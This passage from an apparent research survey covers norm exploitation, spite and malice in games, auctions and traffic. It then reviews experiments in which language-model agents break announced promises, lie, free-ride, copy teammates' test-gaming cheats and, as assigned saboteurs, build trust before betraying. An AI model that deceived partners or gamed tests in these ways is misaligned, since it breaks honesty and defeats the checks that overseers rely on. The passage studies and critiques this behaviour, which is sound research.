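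One proposed remedy is to make the car slightly less predictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving car that moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. When the car and a volunteer were about to meet, the car repeatedly chose at random between full speed and half speed, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model that always leaves some chance of not yielding.

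The pedestrians won 57% of these conflicts. The model fitted their choices best when it assumed that they valued avoiding a collision at only 3 seconds of their time, presumably because the car was too slow to hurt them much. A passenger could also stop the car in an emergency, and did so three times. The pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. They were relying on someone else's duty to protect them, the behaviour that Millard-Ball worries about.

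Soni and Fox suggest that a car might not need to threaten a collision, since people dislike having a vehicle merely come too close. But they didn't compare their car with one that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threat helped.

Waymo has made its cars less deferential. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a product manager who says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He explains that the service couldn't otherwise have expanded in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He doesn't mention exploitation, so the change is only weak evidence that it had become a problem.

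Self-driving cars can't always be counted on to yield. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. Millard-Ball's prediction is about cities where self-driving cars dominate, so the mixed traffic of 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

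### Can everyone exploit a norm?

In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), the philosopher Jon Elster argues that people can gain by appealing to a norm only if others are willing to put that norm ahead of their own interests, so norms can't be merely tools for disguising self-interest. A Typist who argues that pay should match work won't persuade a Checker who doesn't care about fairness. Similarly, the Austin driver gains by going first only because the Waymo will stop.

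Elster adds that people who manipulate norms have to be consistent. An employer who persuades workers to share the burden in a bad year may have to share the profits in a good one. Swedish metalworkers in the 1930s appealed to equality to bring their wages up to those of construction workers, and that appeal restrained them later, when they had more bargaining power. But consistency matters only if the audience remembers the earlier appeal. A program that deals with thousands of strangers could appeal to equality with one and to merit with the next, unless those strangers told each other what it had said.

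Brafman and Tennenholtz's game can be used to work out how far exploitation can spread before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose there are no punishers, and a share *x* of the other agents break the law. A lawbreaker then averages

*10(1 − x) − 5x = 10 − 15x*

For this to exceed the 2 the agent would get if everyone obeyed, *x* must be below 8/15. The threshold is the same as for punishers because other lawbreakers treat the agent as punishers would.

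But this doesn't give any single agent a reason to stop, because in a prisoner's dilemma each agent does better by breaking the law however many others break it, even if they all end up with −5. So although not everyone can profit from exploiting a norm, as Elster's argument implies, agents may keep exploiting it until they have destroyed it.

In the game of Chicken, exploiters do have a reason to stop. In Karpus and colleagues' version, each player gets 70 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. Pushing ahead gives a higher average payoff than yielding only while fewer than 60% of the others push ahead. Above 60%, a selfish driver does better to yield, so some courtesy can survive even among drivers who don't care about each other.

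The limit on exploitation also depends on whether those who obey would ever stop. Bicchieri's norm followers obey only if they believe that enough others do, so a far-sighted exploiter has reason to keep its own violations rare or secret and to want the group to punish everyone else's. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots are programmed so that they cannot disobey. If such robots ran the warehouse, they would keep returning tools however many newcomers left theirs on the floor, and the newcomers would have no reason to return theirs. Adding punishers makes some of the robots' cooperation conditional, as it already is for many people.

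## What changes when an agent wants others to lose?

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, punishers can deter a self-interested newcomer if they make up more than 53% of the law-abiding agents. A spiteful newcomer is harder to deter, because it values both the harm it does and the losses punishers take when they punish it.

### Deterring a spiteful agent

If the newcomer obeys the law, it and its partner get 2 each, which is worth 2 − 2α to the newcomer. If it breaks the law against a plain conformer, it gets 10 and its partner gets −10, which is worth 10 + 10α. Its gain is

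*(10 + 10α) − (2 − 2α) = 8 + 12α*

A punisher that has identified the newcomer defects, and the newcomer's best reply is to defect too. Both get −5, which is worth −5 + 5α to the newcomer. Compared with obeying, it loses

*(2 − 2α) − (−5 + 5α) = 7 − 7α*

With *p* punishers and *c* plain conformers, breaking the law is a losing strategy when *p*(7 − 7α) is greater than *c*(8 + 12α). The punishers' share of the law-abiding agents must therefore exceed

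*(8 + 12α)/(15 + 5α)*

The share of punishers must exceed the original 53% when α = 0 and 80% when α = ½, so a warehouse with 30 law-abiding robots needs 25 punishers instead of 17. At α = 1 the threshold reaches 100%, and even a group made up only of punishers leaves the newcomer indifferent between obeying and breaking the law. When α is above 1, the newcomer would rather have both sides get −5 than both get 2, much as a driver with such an α would rather crash than have both drivers arrive safely.

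The formula assumes, as Brafman and Tennenholtz did, that encounters are random and the threat is known. It also assumes that punishers always recognise the newcomer. If they recognised it only 75% of the time, no number of punishers could deter a newcomer with α = ½.

Deterrence fails at α = 1 because the punisher loses as much as the offender. A designer could change that by letting the punisher keep its usual 2, or even receive the 7 that the newcomer loses and end up with 9, while the punished newcomer still ends up with −5. The table shows the share of punishers that each arrangement requires.

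| Spite weight | Punisher also gets −5 | Punisher keeps its 2 | Punisher receives the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| α = ½ | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| α = 1 | No share is enough | 74% | 59% |

A self-interested newcomer doesn't care who receives the fine, but a spiteful one minds if the punisher profits from it. A sanction that takes *l* from the offender and *k* from the punisher can deter a spiteful offender only if *l* is greater than α*k*, where α is the weight the offender gives to the punisher's loss. Making a punishment harsher therefore adds little deterrence if the punisher's losses rise with it.

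### Bidding to make the winner pay

A spiteful agent can also do harm without breaking any rule. In a second-price auction, bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A self-interested bidder should bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Bidding higher could only make it win at a price above the item's value, and bidding lower could only make it miss a profitable purchase.

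However, a losing bid can determine what the winner pays. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) analyses bidders who, when they lose, subtract α times the winner's profit from their own utility. Suppose A has α = ½ and values an item at $40. A knows that B will bid truthfully and that B's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

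Raising A's bid by a dollar makes B pay a dollar more whenever B still wins. It also adds a 1% chance that A wins at a loss. At a bid of $60 these effects balance. B's value is above $60 with probability 40%, so an extra dollar on the bid costs B 40 cents on average, which is worth 20 cents to A. The extra 1% chance of winning at a loss of about $20 costs A the same 20 cents. So A should bid $60, which has these effects compared with a truthful bid of $40:

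| B's value | Probability | What changes | Average effect on A's profit | Average effect on B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $40 | 40% | Nothing, since A wins either way | $0 | $0 |
| $40 to $60 | 20% | A wins instead of B, at a loss | −$10 | −$10 |
| Above $60 | 40% | B pays $60 instead of $40 | $0 | −$20 |

A gives up $2 on average to cost B $10. With values between 0 and 1, the best bid for a bidder with value *v* is (*v* + α)/(1 + α). Morgan and colleagues work through the case α = 1, where the best bid is (*v* + 1)/2.

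The more A knows about B's value, the less it costs A to reduce B's profit. If A knew that B's value was $90, it could bid $89 and cut B's profit from $50 to $1 at no cost to itself. When the same agents meet in many auctions for similar items, A could estimate B's value from B's earlier bids.

Experiments suggest that some people bid out of spite. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* (2011), bidders who knew each other's values often bid more than the item was worth to them. This was most common among those with the lower value, who did it about half the time. These patterns disappeared when bidders didn't know each other's values. That fits spite better than confusion about the rules, which should have caused overbidding in both cases.

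In another experiment, with 48 people, bidders saw the highest bid before a second round, so they could raise the winner's price without winning the item themselves. According to Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained*, people tended to raise it as much as they could or not at all, and about 70% were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were. Raising the price cost them almost nothing, so even a tiny positive α would have been enough to motivate it. The result therefore shows that some people are spiteful but gives little evidence of how much they would pay to hurt someone.

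When every bidder is spiteful, the seller benefits. Suppose two bidders in Morgan and colleagues' model have α = ½ and each values the item at between $0 and $100. The seller's average revenue in a second-price auction is $50, compared with $33 from self-interested bidders. The item still goes to the bidder who values it more, so the extra $17 comes entirely out of the bidders' profits. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, revenue rises only to $40.

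Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, also found that second-price auctions raise more revenue than first-price auctions when bidders are spiteful. The two raise the same revenue only if all bidders are purely self-interested or care only about their rivals' losses. In first-price auctions, self-interested bidders bid below their true values to leave room for profit, but spiteful bidders bid closer to their true values because they are more reluctant to risk letting a rival win.

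Brandt and colleagues also found that revealing everyone's values reduces revenue in second-price auctions when the bidders are spiteful. Knowing B's value helped A raise the price, but A's bid of $89 was safe only because B was truthful. If B also had α = ½ and expected that bid, it could bid $88 and leave A to pay $88 for something worth $40 to A. B would give up a profit of $1, but A's loss of $48 would be worth 24 to B. The risk of such retaliation may help restrain spiteful bidders who know each other's values.

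Spite also undermines the auction's main purpose, which is to give the item to whoever values it most. In the example, A wins the item even if B values it at $50. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* finds that such misallocation can occur in equilibrium when some bidders are more spiteful than others. A designer who expects spite can change the rules. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) proposes an auction that sometimes pays the losers when someone else gets the item.

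### Punishing the cooperators

Sanctions support cooperation only if they fall on people who don't cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) tested whether they do, with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

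Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce another member's earnings. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In a few cities, they punished these people as harshly as they punished free-riders. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

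| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.90). Across 273 groups, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower, and an extra point of punishment for free-riders with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

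Part of the reason may be that a free-rider has little incentive to contribute more if cooperators get punished too. Low contributors in the cities with the most antisocial punishment responded least to being punished. But the cities that later had the most antisocial punishment also had lower contributions in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished. So antisocial punishment probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

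Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely reason that people in most of the cities paid to punish cooperators. The more punishment people received in one round, the more they punished cooperators in the next. Participants couldn't see who had punished them, but they could guess, because high contributors are the most likely to punish free-riders. A resentful free-rider can therefore use knowledge of who enforces a norm to choose whom to retaliate against.

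Spite, meaning a positive α, is another possible explanation. Each token spent on punishment destroys three of the target's, so anyone with α above ⅓ gains by punishing. But such a person would have the same reason to punish everyone, whatever they had contributed. In most cities, people who contributed more received less antisocial punishment, so spite alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Some of the punishment may even have been well meant, since "antisocial" describes only who was punished and not the motive. Someone who punishes an equal contributor might want both of them to contribute more.

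Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people may resent do-gooders who make them look bad, distrust unusual generosity, or dislike anyone who deviates from the group in either direction. Retaliation may be stronger in societies where people deal mostly with a close circle, because the other players are outsiders.

Antisocial punishment was higher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China is an exception. With only 16 groups of students to compare, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

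The experiment shows a problem for designers who want agents to police each other. If a sanction reduces its target's payoff by *r* times as much as it reduces the punisher's, enough punishers can use it to deter offenders whose α is below *r*. But it also gives any agent whose α is above 1/*r* a reason to punish the innocent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *r* is 1, so both thresholds are 1. In the public goods experiment, *r* is 3, so the thresholds are 3 and ⅓. Raising *r* therefore makes it possible to deter offenders who are more spiteful, but it also gives less spiteful agents a reason to punish the innocent.

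One response is to restrict who can punish. Herrmann and colleagues see their results as a further reason why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. The warehouse's designer could similarly let robots report violations but allow only a trusted supervisor to impose fines. The supervisor would have to check the reports, because a spiteful robot could lie, like the colluders who spread false gossip in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

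### The price of malice

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) examines how much damage a few malicious agents can do to a whole system, using a model of computers on a grid. Each computer's owner can install antivirus software at a cost of 1 or risk a loss of *L* from infection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through unprotected neighbours.

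For example, suppose 90 computers are arranged in ten columns of nine, with *L* = 10, and every second column has the software. The virus starts in a given unprotected column with probability 9/90, so each computer there has an expected loss of 10 × 9/90 = 1. This equals the price of the software, so no owner gains by switching. The total expected cost is 90.

If the owner of one computer in a protected column is malicious and falsely claims to have the software, that computer connects the unprotected columns on either side into a cluster of 19 computers. The expected loss for each of the other 18 owners in the cluster rises to 10 × 19/90, or about 2.1, and the total cost for all honest owners rises to 109. Four such liars, one in each protected column that separates two unprotected ones, raise the total to 286. The honest owners can't protect themselves because they don't know that anyone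 is lying.

Moscibroda and colleagues call this kind of deterioration the "price of malice". To calculate it, they divide the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost full cooperation could achieve, and compare this ratio with and without malicious players. In their model, when the owners suspect nothing, the damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars until all the unprotected areas have merged.

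The total cost can be lower with a liar than without one if the owners know that there is a liar somewhere and prepare for the worst. In the example, one stable arrangement has an extra protected computer in the middle of each unprotected column, which splits the column into two groups of four. One liar can then connect at most two groups, which again makes a cluster of nine. The total cost is about 71 even with the liar, compared with 90 when everyone was honest and no one feared a liar.

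Selfish computer owners buy too little protective software because they ignore how it also protects their neighbours. Fear helps by giving them a selfish reason to buy more, which benefits the neighbours too. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the "Fear Factor", and they proved that in their model it can't reduce costs by a factor of more than about 27. The effect is unreliable because other stable arrangements may cost more, and because it requires extremely cautious owners.

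Malicious players can even help when nobody is especially cautious. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, describe a prisoner's dilemma with three players and a third option, "inspect", which hurts both the inspector and anyone who defects. A malicious player may inspect just to hurt the others, who then cooperate to avoid the harm. It therefore acts as a punisher without caring about the law. This works only if inspecting is at least as harmful as defecting once the others cooperate, because otherwise the malicious player would defect.

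Babaioff and colleagues also found what they call a "windfall of malice" in road traffic. In the simplest version of their example, 100 drivers all start on one busy road, split between two short links and finish on another busy road. Each stage takes 30 minutes, so the whole trip takes 90. Drivers can replace one busy road and a link with a bypass, but it always takes 60 minutes, so nobody gains by using it.

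Suppose ten of the drivers turn malicious and choose the route that delays the others most, which uses both busy roads and both links. The links slow to 31 minutes, so a few of the other drivers switch to a bypass. This reduces traffic on the busy roads, which now take 29 minutes each. The trip takes the remaining 90 drivers 29 + 31 + 29 = 89 minutes, one less than before. The malicious drivers have pushed some drivers onto a route that is better for everyone else, which those drivers previously had no selfish reason to take. When delays rise more steeply with traffic, the benefit can be much larger.

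On other road networks, malicious drivers do serious damage. Babaioff and colleagues describe a network of several parallel routes where a malicious driver can take a long detour through all of them. If there are five routes and delays are proportional to traffic, making 1% of the drivers malicious slows the rest by about 4%.

Malice can raise or lower the total payoff of a group of selfish agents because they often settle on a worse outcome than they could achieve together. If they were already doing as well as they could as a group, malice couldn't improve their total.

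The other drivers are better off with the ten saboteurs than with ten more selfish drivers, but they would be better off still if the saboteurs had stayed at home, when the trip would have taken only 81 minutes. The benefit also depends on the saboteurs being short-sighted. They choose the most harmful route given where the others are driving, without allowing for how the others will respond. A saboteur that anticipated those responses would do more harm by driving normally.

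## Do present AI agents exploit promises, trust and norms?

Babaioff and colleagues studied saboteurs in a mathematical model, but researchers now put language models into similar situations. Some of the models break promises, free-ride and copy each other's cheating. In many of the experiments, however, researchers told the models to maximise their own payoffs, so some of this behaviour may be obedience.

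### Promises that someone else made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-off games for three to five players. Each prompt gave the rules, the action the model had supposedly announced and the actions the others had announced. The model then chose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

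Shi and colleagues sort these deviations into four classes by their effects on the agent and the group, assuming that everyone else does what they announced. Two of the games can illustrate all four classes. In the fishing game, three players each catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In the Diner's Dilemma, three diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2.

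| Class | Example | Effect on the agent | Effect on the others | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | The others announce 2 fish each; the agent announces 3 and takes 5 | +2 | None | 72.9% |
| Selfish | The agent announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one | +3 | −2 each | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | The agent announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one | −3 | +2 each | 27.7% |
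| Sabotaging | The others announce 3 and 4 fish; the agent announces 2 and takes 3 | −2 | −3 and −4 | 19.3% |

"Win-win" overstates the outcome, since the others may gain nothing. Shi and colleagues think most of the sabotage came from mistakes about the limit on the total catch. It could also be a sign of spite, because an agent that put a weight α above 2/7 on the others' combined losses would prefer to wreck the lake.

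The figure for selfish deviations probably understates how willing the models were to gain at others' expense. In one of the games, the Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Whenever a selfish deviation is profitable in that game, a harmless one is more profitable, so even a purely selfish agent would choose the harmless one. In the Diner's Dilemma and a public goods game, the only way to gain by breaking a promise is at the others' expense. Shi and colleagues' detailed results imply that the models took about 70% of those opportunities, almost as high a share as for win-win deviations.

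A bigger problem is that Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models never made these promises themselves. They did this so that every model would face the same choices, and they gave every possible announcement equal weight. An agent that ignored its announcement would therefore contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five-sixths of the time in the three with six. The average is 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. So the overall figure of 56.6% may mostly reflect how often models disregard a line in the prompt that has no effect on their payoff. The prompt also told them to maximise that payoff, and a self-interested agent has no reason to keep a promise in a game it will play only once.

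Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks promises assigned to it would probably also break promises it makes itself. This is plausible, but people have less reason to feel bound by a promise they are told they made than by one they chose to make.

Some results do show models using what others had announced. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the group go. GPT-5 chose the best reply to the others' announcements in every scenario, whatever it had announced itself. It acted as if the others would keep their promises and gave no weight to its own, as an agent exploiting a norm of promise-keeping would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario with three or four players, even when this would lose it money if the others kept their word. Perhaps it expected them to switch too.

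GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 cases and found that the models rarely acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that in most cases the models sought payoffs without reflection. But the models were told to give only brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention its promise is weak evidence that it overlooked it.

### Promises of their own

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The table shows how often agents did not act as they had announced in groups that ran on a single model.

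| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (El Farol) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

None of the models had a fixed level of honesty. Where they broke the most promises, more than 90% of the broken promises were already in the private plan, so the agents had rarely changed their minds after promising. The prompt may have suggested saying one thing and planning another, though, since it asked separately what the agent planned to do and what it would say in public.

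Broken promises didn't always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke almost every promise. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned almost 3 each, when 3 each was the most the five could earn together.

More honesty didn't always lead to more cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the same game, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale as they learned to predict one another, but they remained just as selfish and still earned only 2 each.

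Llama earned less than the other agents when it joined four GPT or four Claude agents. It averaged 0.82 while the GPT agents averaged 2.37, and 0.02 while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one gets −1.8, and the others get 3.2 each. The averages are what would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

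Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. This would help explain why Llama earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama agents in their own groups ordered the cheap dish even when all the others had announced the expensive one. The other models also didn't need to single Llama out. A selfish diner does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order, so these models would have profited from any partner that sometimes cooperated.

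### Free-riders and strategies written to order

An agent can also exploit cooperation without promising anything. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds, giving each agent 20 tokens per round. In each round, an agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. If all seven were in the same group, a contributed token returned 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

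The table shows six of the nine models and settings that they tested. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Decisions to free-ride | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
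| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

None of the four ordinary chat models ever free-rode. Most of the reasoning models did at least some of the time, though o3-mini on medium reasoning never did. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, where some reasoning models followed their incentives closely. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so it's hard to separate the effect of reasoning from other features of that company's training.

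The behaviour of o1-mini suggests that it uses some social knowledge. It joined the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and in one explanation it reasoned that others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that nobody there could penalise it for contributing nothing. Most of the other o1-mini agents did the same, so there were soon few contributions left to exploit. The agents earned slightly less than they would have if nobody had ever contributed or paid to sanction anyone.

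Models can also write strategies for exploiting others when asked. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. The table shows the average payoff per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the simplest prompt.

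| | Against an aggressive strategy | Against a cooperative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive strategy earns** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative strategy earns** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

The aggressive strategies did better than their cooperative partners, but not as well as two cooperative strategies did together. Most cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so they soon stopped cooperating with an aggressor. A self-interested user choosing which kind to request would do better with a cooperative strategy if at least 23% of opponents were cooperative. For Claude's strategies, the threshold is only about 9%. A spiteful user might choose differently, because against a cooperative opponent, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies are the better choice for anyone with α above about 0.63.

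Willis and colleagues asked the models for aggressive strategies, so their results show what the models could do when asked, not what they would do otherwise. Claude still often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the prompt described academics sharing research findings, but it complied when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so Claude's willingness depended on the social setting.

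### Selfish starts in a rich lake

More selfish agents do not always make a group worse off. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated societies of agents that fish in a shared lake. Each agent began with a short statement of its values, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish agent. In each round, agents decided how hard to fish, chose whether to give up some of their own resources to punish one another, and voted on a rule for the group. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

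The fish grew back at a rate *r*, up to the lake's capacity *K*. Each round, a lake could replace a catch of at most *rK*/4, which was 5% of capacity in the harsh lake and 15% in the rich one. In the harsh lake, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they began as altruists. Groups running on smaller models soon collapsed whether they began as altruistic or selfish. In the rich lake, the smaller models often lasted longer when they began as selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little to feed themselves.

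The starting values had little influence overall. In the rich lake, the proportion of altruists explained about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the choice of model explained 28%. The "selfish" agents could also change their minds, so their α wasn't fixed at zero. In one variation, agents could vote on a rule but couldn't see how well others were doing. Groups that started selfish lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 for all groups in that variation. A shared rule may have restrained the selfish agents while still letting them eat enough.

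Gupta and colleagues gave the agents no table of payoffs, partly to stop them from recalling a standard solution, so the results are harder to dismiss as textbook answers. But they measured success by the group's survival, so the results don't show whether selfish agents prospered at the expense of altruists.

### Conventions as targets

An agent that dislikes a convention can try to replace it by refusing to follow it. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that a minority of language model agents can overturn their group's convention by always using an alternative. The minority takes advantage of the other agents' efforts to coordinate.

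A simple model shows how a committed minority could change a group's convention. Suppose that in each round, every ordinary agent in a large group looks at what three random members did in the previous round and copies the majority. If 10% of the group always use a new word for something, its use rises to about 17% and stops there. If 20% always use it, the whole group eventually adopts it. The tipping point is one in nine, or about 11%. Real language models don't follow such a simple rule, so their tipping points will differ.

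Holding out for a different convention can serve an agent's own interests. Suppose it gets 1 per round by following the current convention, 0 while it holds out and 2 once the others have switched. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding out is worthwhile if the switch takes no more than six rounds. The researchers made the minority in the experiment stubborn, so the experiment shows that conventions are vulnerable but not that models would choose to attack them.

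Agents can also stop following a norm without anyone trying to undermine it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, 4% when they could see a record that held only honest work, and 94% when the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted.

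In another test, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold for other tasks. Vaid notes that in another group's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

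A self-interested agent that wants its work accepted has a reason to cheat once it learns that cheating gets accepted. Some of the results fit this well. When told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, even though they had seen no other agent do it. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%.

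But 68% is still far too high for agents that care only about acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that cheating may spread because an accepted cheat acts as permission, or because the record supplies a method, since it contains code that passes a test no program can pass without cheating. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second, so both probably contribute.

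An agent that wanted its team to cheat would therefore need to get only one cheat accepted, and arguing for the cheat would add little. When the cheater posted a message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Warnings from honest agents were more effective, but only if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted.

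Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

### Strategy, role-play or a textbook answer?

Some experiments tell certain agents to deceive. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 played repeated games of Avalon, in which a few saboteurs secretly try to make the group's missions fail. Players with good reputations got onto about 46% more teams, so saboteurs had reason to seem trustworthy. In 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning, saboteurs let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones, compared with 27 of 76 games with low reasoning. This is strategic use of trust, and more reasoning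 seems to help with it, though 12 games is a very small sample. But the rules of Avalon require saboteurs to deceive, and the tactic is well known among human players.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) also assigned agents their bad intentions. In a simplified New York, some agents running on Qwen3-4B tried to reach a destination while others tried to persuade them to pass billboards. Even in the travellers' best result after training, 70.7% of them reached a billboard at some point, although they rejected more than 90% of the suggestions to go to one. Repeated attempts may explain part of this, since a traveller that gives in 10% of the time has a 72% chance of giving in at least once in 12 attempts. Some travellers may also have come across a billboard on their own. The experiment shows how a persistent adversary might eventually persuade a fairly cautious agent, but it can't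 show whether a model would become an adversary without being told to.

Instructions can't explain all exploitation by AI agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, but o1-mini still free-rode, even when they retold the game as a story. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents competing for resources misled each other about their planned attacks even without permission to lie. Explicit permission led to more bluffs and diversions but had less effect on direct betrayal.

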